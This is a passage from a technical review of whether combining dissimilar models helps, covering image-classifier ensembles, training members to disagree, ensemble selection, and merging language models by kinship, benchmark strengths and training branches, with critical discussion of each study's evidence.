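SimCLR learns by matching altered copies of the same image, while CLIP and ALIGN learn by matching images with text. Models whose training differed more shared fewer errors and formed better ensembles. Pairing ResNet-50 with ALIGN, which had no training on ImageNet labels, gave an accuracy almost seven points higher than that of the better model alone.

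The ensemble benefits only if it sides with the correct model more than half the time. Let $q$ be the share of images that exactly one model gets right, and $c$ the share of those that the ensemble gets right. If the ensemble keeps every answer that both models get right and corrects none that both get wrong, its gain over their mean accuracy is

$$G = \left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)q.$$

On this simplified account, when only one of its models is correct, the ensemble of two ResNet-50 networks gives the correct answer about 61% of the time, and the ensemble with ALIGN about 82% of the time. If the ALIGN ensemble had also been at 61%, its larger disagreement alone would have produced a gain of 2.6 points over the mean, but the actual gain was 7.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from how often the ensemble resolved disagreements correctly, which a count of disagreements doesn't measure.

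Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues traced this to specialisation. When only one of CLIP-S and ResNet-50 classified an image correctly, the correct model was more confident. CLIP-S did better on images of man-made objects and ResNet-50 on images of nature. Two ResNet-50 networks with different starting weights showed no such pattern, so when they disagreed, confidence was a poor guide to which one was right.

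The simplified account leaves out images that both models get wrong. The ensemble corrected about 1% of these for two ResNet-50 networks, 3% for a pair with different architectures and 7% for the pair with CLIP-S. So models trained differently are also more likely to produce a right answer when their two wrong ones are combined.

The results change when the models are not equally accurate. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also paired the same ResNet-50 with much stronger models:

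| Stronger model | Its accuracy | Images only one gets right | Ensemble accuracy | Change from the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-1k | 82.85 | 15.93 | 84.28 | +1.43 |
| CLIP-L | 85.04 | 16.38 | 85.36 | +0.32 |
| ViT-H/14 | 88.31 | 16.46 | 87.48 | −0.83 |
| MPL | 90.24 | 17.41 | 88.97 | −1.27 |

Disagreement is similar in all four pairs and slightly higher where the ensemble does worst, because a large gap in accuracy creates disagreement by itself. ResNet-50 is right where BiT-1k is wrong on nearly 5% of all images, and right where MPL is wrong on less than 2%. In the rest of the disagreements, ResNet-50 is wrong.

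A weaker model can still improve an ensemble if its training was different enough. CLIP-S scored 63.25% without fine-tuning, yet adding it to ResNet-50 raised accuracy to about 78%, slightly more than adding a second ResNet-50 did. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also started with BiT-1k and added only models that scored below 78%, choosing each one to maximise the ensemble's accuracy. The ensemble reached 86.66%, but they don't describe using separate images to choose the models, so the figure may be optimistic.

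These experiments are limited as evidence about robustness in two ways. The most diverse models were trained on different and much larger collections of images, so they brought the ensemble more data as well as different errors. The accuracy figures are also for ordinary ImageNet images, not shifted ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested whether combined features transfer to another dataset, Pascal VOC, but they trained a new classifier on that dataset, which is a different problem from classifying shifted images without further training.

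Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence on shifted data in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They formed 1,050 ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four networks of similar quality drawn at random from a pool with many architectures. They compared these mixed ensembles with single-architecture ensembles, using CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted images, as the shifted data. When the members had the same mean loss, the mixed ensembles generally had lower ensemble loss on both ordinary and shifted images. The ImageNet comparison is limited because it included only three single-architecture ensembles.

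Ramé and colleagues similarly found on art that giving the members different starting layers made their ensemble more accurate. Diversity thus seems to help on shifted data when it doesn't make the individual members less accurate. This is compatible with the finding that mixed ensembles have no effective robustness, because those ensembles also improve on ordinary data.

### Training members to disagree

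Developers can also train the members together and reward them for disagreeing. In 2023, Abe and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on 574 ensembles. The clearest of them starts from the gap between the members' mean loss and the ensemble's loss, which plays the same role as Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity term. For members' predictions $f_m$, their mean $\bar f$ and the correct label $y$, the ensemble minimises

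$$\ell(y,\bar f) + (1+\gamma)\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(y,f_m) - \ell(y,\bar f)\right].$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, the ensemble's loss cancels out and leaves only the members' mean loss, which is the same as training them separately. When $\gamma$ is −0.5, the gap counts half as much, so disagreement is penalised less. A positive $\gamma$ penalises disagreement more. Of the other three methods, one rewards or penalises the variance of the probabilities that members give to the correct category. The other two each reward or penalise a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart several sets of probabilities are.

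Abe and colleagues applied these methods to small networks, such as the eight-layer ResNet-8, and to large ones, such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The effects depended on size:

| Networks | Training for more disagreement | Training for less disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 56% of 82 got worse, 40% were unchanged and 4% improved |
| Large | 61% of 134 ensembles got worse and 29% were unchanged | 74% of 149 were unchanged or improved |

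On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks scored 71.49%. Rewarding disagreement lowered this to 71.10% with $\gamma$ at −0.5 and to 70.16% with $\gamma$ at −0.9. Mildly penalising disagreement gave 71.37%. That difference is probably too small to matter, especially as Abe and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs and measure the variation between them.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 followed the same pattern as accuracy on ordinary test images. Training large networks to disagree therefore gave no benefit under this mild shift to offset the accuracy lost on ordinary images.

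Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the share of predictions that are already confident and correct. If four members all give the correct category a probability of 99%, the ensemble's loss is 0.01. If one member drops to 59%, disagreement rises, but the ensemble's probability falls to 89% and its loss rises to 0.12. The other members can't make up for this, because no probability can exceed 100%. Numerical predictions have no such limit. If the correct value is 10, two networks that both predict 10 can shift to 8 and 12 and still average 10.

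Ideally, training models to disagree would create disagreement only on images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. Abe and colleagues checked how an ordinary ensemble classified each test image and found that the images with the most disagreement after this training were mostly ones the ordinary ensemble already got right. This happened with both small and large networks, but small networks have more to gain from disagreement because more of their predictions are uncertain or wrong.

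Further experiments fit this explanation. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks with squared error, as in numerical prediction, the networks could benefit from extra disagreement. The harm was also smaller with label smoothing, which discourages predictions close to 100%. It is less clear why penalising disagreement does large networks so little harm. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty may reduce variance in the same way as making a network larger, but they don't test this.

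Some researchers have trained ensembles to be diverse so that they resist adversarial attacks. In reviewing earlier methods, Abe and colleagues list one of these, DivTrain, as better than an ordinary ensemble against a specific attack. Success against one attack doesn't show that an ensemble would resist others, and it is weak evidence of robustness to naturally shifted data.

### Choosing members from a pool

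Choosing diverse models from a finished pool leaves each model unchanged, so it avoids the damage that training for diversity can do. But it can still mean passing over models that would make a better ensemble. Suppose one group of networks has a mean loss of 0.60 and disagreement lowers the ensemble's loss by 0.10, while another group has a mean loss of 0.40 and a reduction of 0.03. The first group is more diverse, but its ensemble has a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.37 for the second.

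In a 2023 comparison of mixed ensembles, Abe and colleagues found that the best ensembles, on both ordinary and shifted data, consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed little. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the most diverse ensemble was the best. Ensembles of smaller neural networks followed the same pattern as random forests, becoming both better and more diverse as Abe and colleagues made the networks wider or deeper. Beyond a certain network size, the ensembles kept improving while their diversity fell.

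Choosing members by validation accuracy carries a different risk. Wortsman and colleagues formed prediction ensembles from the same 72 CLIP models that they used for weight averaging, with these accuracies in percent:

| Combination | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedily selected ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Average of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
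| Greedily selected average | 81.03 | 50.75 |

Selection raised the ensemble's ImageNet accuracy by 0.71 points and lowered its accuracy on shifted data by 1.33 points. When the models' weights were averaged instead, selection raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.06 points and lowered accuracy on shifted data by 0.70 points. Error barriers between weights can't explain the ensemble's drop, because an ensemble doesn't average its members' weights. The drop must come from which models the search kept, how many it kept, or both.

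The selected ensemble probably had fewer and more similar members, but these figures don't include a measure of diversity. A comparison with random ensembles of the same size would help separate the effect of size from the effect of how members were chosen. Here, the ensemble that did better on ImageNet did worse on shifted data, so the close link between ordinary and shifted accuracy in the 2022 study by Abe and colleagues doesn't always hold.

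*Q(D)O-ES* (Purucker, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracking diversity improves selection in automated machine learning, where software trains many kinds of model on a dataset and combines some of them into an ensemble. The usual method, greedy ensemble selection, tries every model at each step, as greedier search does, but it can add the same model more than once. Choosing model A twice and model B once gives A two thirds of the weight.

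Their two alternatives keep a whole collection of promising ensembles. They create new ones by adding a random model to an existing ensemble, or by combining two ensembles, and return the one with the best validation score:

- QO-ES keeps the ensembles with the best scores, whatever their diversity.
- QDO-ES sorts ensembles by how diverse they are and keeps the best in each range. A diverse ensemble can therefore survive, and lead to better ones, even if a less diverse ensemble currently scores higher.

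QDO-ES measures diversity by how strongly the members' losses correlate and how similar their settings are. It uses diversity to widen the search but doesn't require or reward it in the final ensemble.

Purucker and colleagues ran all three methods on 71 classification datasets, with up to 50 models to choose from per dataset and the same number of evaluations for each method. They used two measures of accuracy and analysed datasets with two categories separately from those with more, which gave four comparisons. On validation data, both new methods beat greedy ensemble selection by a statistically significant margin in all four. On test data, they ranked ahead in three of the four, but none of the differences was significant.

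The effect of diversity also changed between validation and test data. QDO-ES ranked ahead of QO-ES in all four comparisons on validation data, though not significantly. It ranked behind QO-ES in three of the four on test data. Purucker and colleagues conclude that diversity can help in principle but increases the risk of overfitting, because the spread of diversity on the validation data may not carry over to new data. On some datasets, the selected ensembles did worse on test data than the best single model, which could not happen on validation data.

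Variety in the pool of candidates seemed to help. Purucker and colleagues cut each pool to 50 models, either by taking the 50 best or by keeping the best models from every family of algorithms. The first kind of pool had an average of 2.8 different algorithms, and the second had 15.3. When they tuned each method on the other datasets, the more varied pool always performed better. Having different kinds of model to choose from was more clearly useful than tracking diversity during the search.

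The validation and test data came from the same source, so overfitting alone removed the significant advantage. On shifted data, a search would face both overfitting and the difference between the validation and test data.

### Which findings apply to averaged models

The largest gains from diversity came from ensembles of models whose weights can't be averaged. A ResNet-50 and ALIGN have different architectures, so their weights don't correspond. Even models with the same architecture generally can't be averaged if their pretraining differed.

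Models pooled for averaging usually differ only in random seed, hyperparameters and sometimes training objective. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that changing the hyperparameters of a ResNet-50 made little difference. The share of images that only one model in a pair got right rose from 8.5% to at most 11.3%, and no pair with different hyperparameters beat the pair that differed only in starting weights by more than 0.22 points. Those networks didn't share pretrained weights. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to have even more errors in common, so a search among them has less useful diversity to find.

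The comparison with larger single networks matters less for weight averaging than for ensembles. Running an ensemble of four networks takes four times the computation of running one, and that computation could be used to run a larger network instead. An averaged model takes no more computation to run than one of its ingredients, so it is useful even if a larger network could match it. The ingredients can also be large networks, as in the record-setting average of ViT-G/14 models.

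The harm from training for disagreement doesn't apply directly to diversity-ranked search, which chooses among finished models and rejects any that lower validation accuracy. The search may still accept a very different candidate when another would have improved the average more. If developers trained the models to disagree, they would probably lose accuracy, as happened with large ensembles, and the weights might also move too far apart to average.

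The warning about overfitting applies directly to averaged models, because the risk comes from using the validation set repeatedly, however the models are combined. Diversity-ranked search can test many more averages than greedy search, and each extra test is another chance to accept a model that happens to do well on the validation images.

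## Does choosing dissimilar models help when merging language models?

Merging dissimilar language models can raise average benchmark scores, but most experiments don't separate the effect of dissimilarity from the effects of the particular models' skills and accuracy. The evidence is clearest for branches of one training run that all reached nearly the same training loss. None of the results below shows how a merged language model performs on shifted data.

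### What changes with language models

The image experiments mostly averaged models trained for the same task. Developers of language models often merge models trained for different tasks, such as mathematics and conversation, so two dissimilar models may have different skills.

Researchers usually judge merged models by their mean score over several benchmarks, which rewards breadth. Suppose one model scores 80 on mathematics and 40 on coding, and another scores 40 and 80. A merged model that scores 65 on both has a higher mean than either original model (65 against 60), although it is worse than each of them at its stronger task. The higher mean doesn't show that the merged model would do better on unfamiliar versions of either task.

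Developers also merge repeatedly, which is possible because a merged model has the same architecture as the models it came from. Many use spherical interpolation (SLERP), which moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

### Model kinship

*Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines "kinship" as the similarity between models' fine-tuning updates, measured by Pearson correlation, cosine or Euclidean distance. For more than two models, kinship is the average over all pairs.

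They first studied merges that volunteers had published, all descended from Mistral-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights. They measured the gain from a merge as the new model's average score on six benchmarks minus the mean of its parents' averages. Kinship, measured by Pearson correlation, correlated with this gain at −0.50 (p = 0.063) and with the gain's absolute size at −0.59 (p = 0.023). Less related parents therefore tended to produce larger changes in score, which could be gains or losses.

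Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because merging two nearly identical models changes almost nothing. The sample also seems small, since the p-values are consistent with about 15 merges. The appendix lists 37, with gains ranging from −5.96 to +2.89 points.

In one sequence of 14 merges, the parent models became more alike as the scores rose. Over the last six merges, kinship was at least 0.93 and no merge raised the score by more than 0.25 points. Hu and colleagues compare this to inbreeding and suggest stopping when the best models have a kinship above 0.9.

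For a controlled test, they started with three Mistral-7B models: MetaMath, trained for mathematics, Instruct, trained to follow instructions, and OpenChat, trained for conversation. They scored each model on school mathematics (GSM8K), commonsense reasoning (Winogrande) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Their greedy strategy runs as follows:

1. Merge every pair of starting models and add the results to the pool.
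2. Score the whole pool and keep the three best models as parents.
3. Merge every pair of parents and add the results to the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the top three stop changing.

The modified strategy adds one merge to each generation from the second onwards, combining the best model with the model least related to it. The table gives average scores over the three benchmarks.

| Generation | Greedy: best new model | With added step: best new model | Model from the added step |
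|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.84 | 66.84 | – |
| 2 | 68.72 | 68.72 | 68.11 |
| 3 | 68.59 | 69.06 | 68.15 |
| 4 | 68.53 | 69.03 | 68.49 |
| 5 | – | 69.13 | 68.36 |

The greedy strategy stopped improving in the second generation, at a score of 68.72. The parents in its later merges had kinships of 0.93 to 0.98, which left little to combine. The added step raised the best score by 0.41 points, to 69.13.

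None of the models from the added step was the best in its generation. The first scored 68.11, but merging it with the 68.72 model produced the 69.06 model of the third generation. A search that kept only the best merge at each step would have discarded the 68.11 model and missed this later merge.

The dissimilar model probably contributed a missing skill. The greedy strategy's best model seems to descend only from MetaMath and OpenChat, and it scored 50.94 on TruthfulQA, while Instruct alone scored 68.26. The first model from the added step has the same scores on all three benchmarks as a merge of all three starting models, so the added step probably brought Instruct back in. Compared with the greedy strategy's best model, the final model gained 3.9 points on TruthfulQA and lost 1.8 on GSM8K and 0.7 on Winogrande.

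Random merging also produced a model with those same three scores, and reached 68.55 without measuring kinship. The modified strategy had more chances to find a high score, because it made 19 merges and the greedy strategy made 11. Hu and colleagues also used the same benchmarks to choose parents and to calculate the final scores, and they ended the modified run once it was ahead.

Two supplementary runs also favoured the added step. In one, a coding model replaced Instruct and a coding benchmark replaced Winogrande, and the best score was 47.34 for the greedy strategy and 48.47 with the added step. In the other, which used three Llama-2 models, the best score was 53.2 without the added step and 53.4 with it. Each of the three comparisons was run only once, and none includes a control that adds the same number of random merges.

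### Choosing models with different strengths

*Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences in models' benchmark scores instead of their weights. The method needs a benchmark divided into categories, such as the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether language models call software tools correctly. Across the models on that leaderboard, scores for different kinds of multi-turn conversation correlate at 0.96 to 0.98. But scores for basic multi-turn conversations correlate at only 0.07 with scores for requests collected from real users, so a model can be strong in one of these two categories and weak in the other.

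The method finds categories that correlate weakly with at least one other category and picks the best model for each. It then tries shares from 10% to 90% for the chosen models, in steps of ten points, and keeps the mixture with the highest average score. Maiti and colleagues also tested equal averages, which separate the effect of choosing models from that of tuning their shares. The table gives accuracy in percent.

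| Benchmark and model size | Best single model | All models, equal shares | Chosen models, equal shares | Chosen models, tuned shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 70 billion weights | 78.56 | 68.33 | 78.40 | 80.68 |
| Tool use, 8 billion weights | 72.37 | 69.80 | 74.01 | 76.50 |
| Multilingual mathematics, 7 billion weights | 50.9 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 51.7 |
| Long documents, 70 billion weights | 27.44 | 27.44 | 27.85 | 28.00 |

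Choosing which models to average improved on the uniform average by 0.4 to 10.1 points. With equal shares, though, the average of the chosen models beat the best single model in only two of the four tests. Beating it in all four required tuning the shares.

Merging can combine models' different strengths, as it did for tool use among the 8-billion-weight models. xLAM scored 69.5% on multi-turn conversations, while the other two chosen models scored below 40%. One of those, ToolACE, scored 80.2% on real users' requests, compared with 66.5% for xLAM. The merged model scored 70.0% on conversations and 74.3% on users' requests, so it kept xLAM's strength in conversations and closed more than half of xLAM's gap to ToolACE on users' requests.

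Looking for weakly correlated categories may not have been necessary. The three chosen 8-billion-weight models were also the three with the highest overall accuracy, so ranking by accuracy would have picked the same set. Among the four 70-billion-weight models, however, the method kept the weakest, with 54.5% overall, and dropped one with 62.3%. Leaving out the dropped model raised the equal average by ten points, which suggests that it averaged badly with the others. The comparison doesn't include greedy search, which might also have rejected that model.

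The scores are probably too high as well. These benchmarks have no separate validation set, so Maiti and colleagues chose the models and tuned their shares on the same leaderboard scores they report. With three models, they compare 36 mixtures plus the equal average and report the best.

As a check, they tested the tool-use models on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The merged models were never more than 1.1 points below the best ingredient, so tuning for tool use did little harm to these other skills. The check doesn't show how large the gain would be on new tool-use questions. It also doesn't test shifted data, because these benchmarks cover different tasks.

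Averaging also helped when models weren't selected for different strengths. About 500 individual models had a mean tool-use accuracy of 49.85%, while about 100 random merges had a mean of 52.75%.

### Measuring each model's contribution

Maiti and colleagues used Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, to check their choices afterwards. If $v(C)$ is the score of the model made by averaging a set $C$, the Shapley value of model $i$ among $n$ models is

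$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all possible orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of models that come before $i$. It is the average change in score when the model joins, over every order in which the models could have joined.

In the multilingual mathematics test, the models that were best in the least correlated categories formed the pair with the highest contribution. This is consistent with the selection method, but high Shapley values can come from accuracy alone. Suppose model A scores 40, model B scores 50, the model made by averaging them scores 52, and an empty set counts as 0. A's Shapley value is the mean of its own score, 40, and the 2 points it adds to B, which is 21. B's is the mean of 50 and the 12 points it adds to A, which is 31. Most of each value comes from the model's own score.

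Merging helped little when the candidate models had similar strengths. On a translation benchmark with 36 language directions, no model was clearly the best on any particular group of directions. The merged model had an average score of 39.19, compared with 39.07 for the best single model.

### Different models that don't merge well

Models with different strengths can still merge badly, depending on the method. Maiti and colleagues found that fine-tuning updates were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.042. Their weighted average worked, but two popular alternatives failed on the same models.

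TIES discards the smallest changes from the pretrained weights. Where the models changed a weight in opposite directions, it keeps the changes in the majority direction and discards the rest. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges those that remain. In tool use, the 8-billion-weight models merged by these methods scored 43% to 44%, compared with 76.5% for the weighted average and at least 67.8% for each of the fine-tuned models used in the merge. The models merged by TIES and DARE got none of the multi-turn conversations right.

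Maiti and colleagues attribute part of this failure to conflicts between the updates. For 53% of the weights that fine-tuning had changed, at least one model's update went in the opposite direction from the others. This rose to 82% for the largest changes, and TIES relies on the assumption that those carry the shared signal. Forcing the models to agree can therefore remove what each had learned.

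Hu and colleagues saw a similar failure with their three starting models, whose kinships were all close to zero. TIES cut the score on school mathematics to 8.8%, while a plain linear merge reached 68.5%. SLERP was also unreliable, because when they merged the three models one after another, the average score over the three benchmarks was 58.8, 61.4 or 68.1, depending on the order.

Low kinship alone didn't predict whether merging would help. In the first generation, the three pairs had kinships between −0.02 and 0.05, but their gains were −0.6, −0.03 and +1.84 points. In the second generation, two pairs with kinships of 0.57 and 0.58 each lost nearly four points.

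### Predicting which merge will work

If the best merging method varies from pair to pair, a developer could try to predict it from measurements of the models. Bolton and colleagues use their similarity-based predictor to choose among linear averaging, SLERP and TIES. Linear averaging was best in 96 of the predictor's 240 training merges, SLERP in 88 and TIES in 56.

Each pair combined a specialist in the test task with a model trained for something else. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between the two the merged model closed:

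$$\text{gap closed} = 100 \times \frac{\text{merged} - \text{other model}}{\text{specialist} - \text{other model}}.$$

A value of 0 means the merged model is no better than the other model on the specialist's task, and 100 means it matches the specialist. The predictor's choices closed 65.0% of the gap on average across coding, mathematics, multilingual tasks and answering with retrieved information or tools. Always using linear averaging, the best fixed method, closed 41.8%.

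The similarity measures seem to provide most of the information useful for predicting the best method. Giving the predictor the task's identity as well raised its accuracy by only about two to four percentage points. But some of the measures use inputs from the task, so they may already partly identify it.

These results support using similarity to choose a merging method, but they don't show whether dissimilar models merge better. The predictor is a small neural network, so it could learn that the same difference between models favours one method in some cases and another in others. The main comparisons also test ways of merging a fixed set of models, not whether favouring dissimilar models would improve the set.

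Developers can also use the predictor to choose the order in which they merge several models. In merges of three, this order closed 11 to 47 percentage points more of the gap than a random order with the same sequence of methods. Part of this gain may come from unequal weights. Averaging two models equally, then averaging the result equally with a third, gives the last model half the weight and the others a quarter each. Putting the specialist last would therefore help it keep its skill, however similar it is to the other models.

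The same predictor also worked on models with 111 billion weights without retraining. In merges of three, its choices left the merged model 7.8% below the specialist on average, compared with 12.4% for the best fixed method. Bolton and colleagues also describe an experiment under "distribution shift", but they use the term to mean that a new kind of model joins the pool, and the results are still benchmark scores.

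### Branches of one training run

*Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest case to the image experiments because its models were trained differently but for the same purpose. Each model starts from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a pretrained language model, and continues training on the same kind of data, but the models differ in data order, learning rate, batch size, learning-rate schedule or optimiser.

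A branch qualifies only if its training loss is at most 1% above the standard run's after the same amount of training. Huang and colleagues then average the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss within each qualifying branch, and average the results across branches. When every branch contributes the same number of checkpoints, this equals a plain average of all the selected checkpoints.

Two stages of averaging are useful to distinguish because they reduce different kinds of variation. With $N$ branches and $K$ checkpoints from each, the expected loss above the minimum is

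$$B + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{N K_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ comes from fluctuations along a branch, and $V_{\text{between}}$ comes from differences that persist throughout a branch. $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of checkpoints, which is below $K$ when their fluctuations are positively correlated. $B$ is the error left in the average model, including any error that all branches share. The formula assumes that the branches are independent and lie in a single bowl-shaped region of low loss, which is stricter than requiring the averaged weights to lie close together.

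Suppose $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.06, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.04 and the checkpoints fluctuate independently. Averaging 12 checkpoints from one branch leaves a variance of 0.005 + 0.04 = 0.045. Averaging six from each of two branches leaves 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025, because the second branch halves the variance between branches. Adding more checkpoints from one branch would reduce only the first term.

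Huang and colleagues tested three branches of Ling-3.0-Tiny, a model with 7.9 billion weights that uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. The table gives the average benchmark score when the branches together get as much training as a single run, and when every branch is trained to full length, which increases the total.

| Method | Matched training | Expanded training |
|---|---|---|
| Average within one run | 68.55 | – |
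| Average of the branches' final checkpoints | 68.43 | 68.67 |
| Average of the best checkpoints from each branch | 68.72 | 68.96 |

With the same total training, averaging across several branches scored 0.17 points higher than averaging within one run, even though each branch was shorter. After identical fine-tuning, the advantage was 0.28 points. With a smaller model of 2 billion weights, the advantage before fine-tuning was only 0.09 points. These differences are small, and each score in the table comes from the best configuration tried for that method.

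A separate comparison held the number of checkpoints constant. One average used 12 checkpoints from a single run, saved every 12.5 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The other used six from each of two runs, saved every 25 billion tokens. Both methods chose from the same number of candidates, and the average across two runs scored higher at every point compared, so the number of checkpoints doesn't explain the difference. But two runs of the same length take twice as much compute as one, and the gain was much smaller in the comparison that matched total training.

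The choice of checkpoints also suggests that diversity helps. Averaging the same number of checkpoints from each of the three full-length branches gave 68.96, while averaging the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss overall gave 68.76. Validation loss was therefore useful for choosing within a branch, but the average did better when each branch contributed equally. Averaging every checkpoint gave only 68.60, so checkpoint quality still mattered.

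Pairs of branches that differed more tended to gain more from merging. For each pair, Huang and colleagues measured the cosine between the main directions in which the two branches' weights had moved. The correlation between this cosine and the relative gain in benchmark score was −0.80. There were only ten pairs, and each of the five branches appears in four of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.005 suggests.

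They propose using this cosine to choose branches before merging, but a correlation across pairs doesn't show that this would work better than choosing by validation loss. The 1% screen probably matters too, because it removes many of the bad runs that may explain why selecting similar updates worked well in the CLIP pool.
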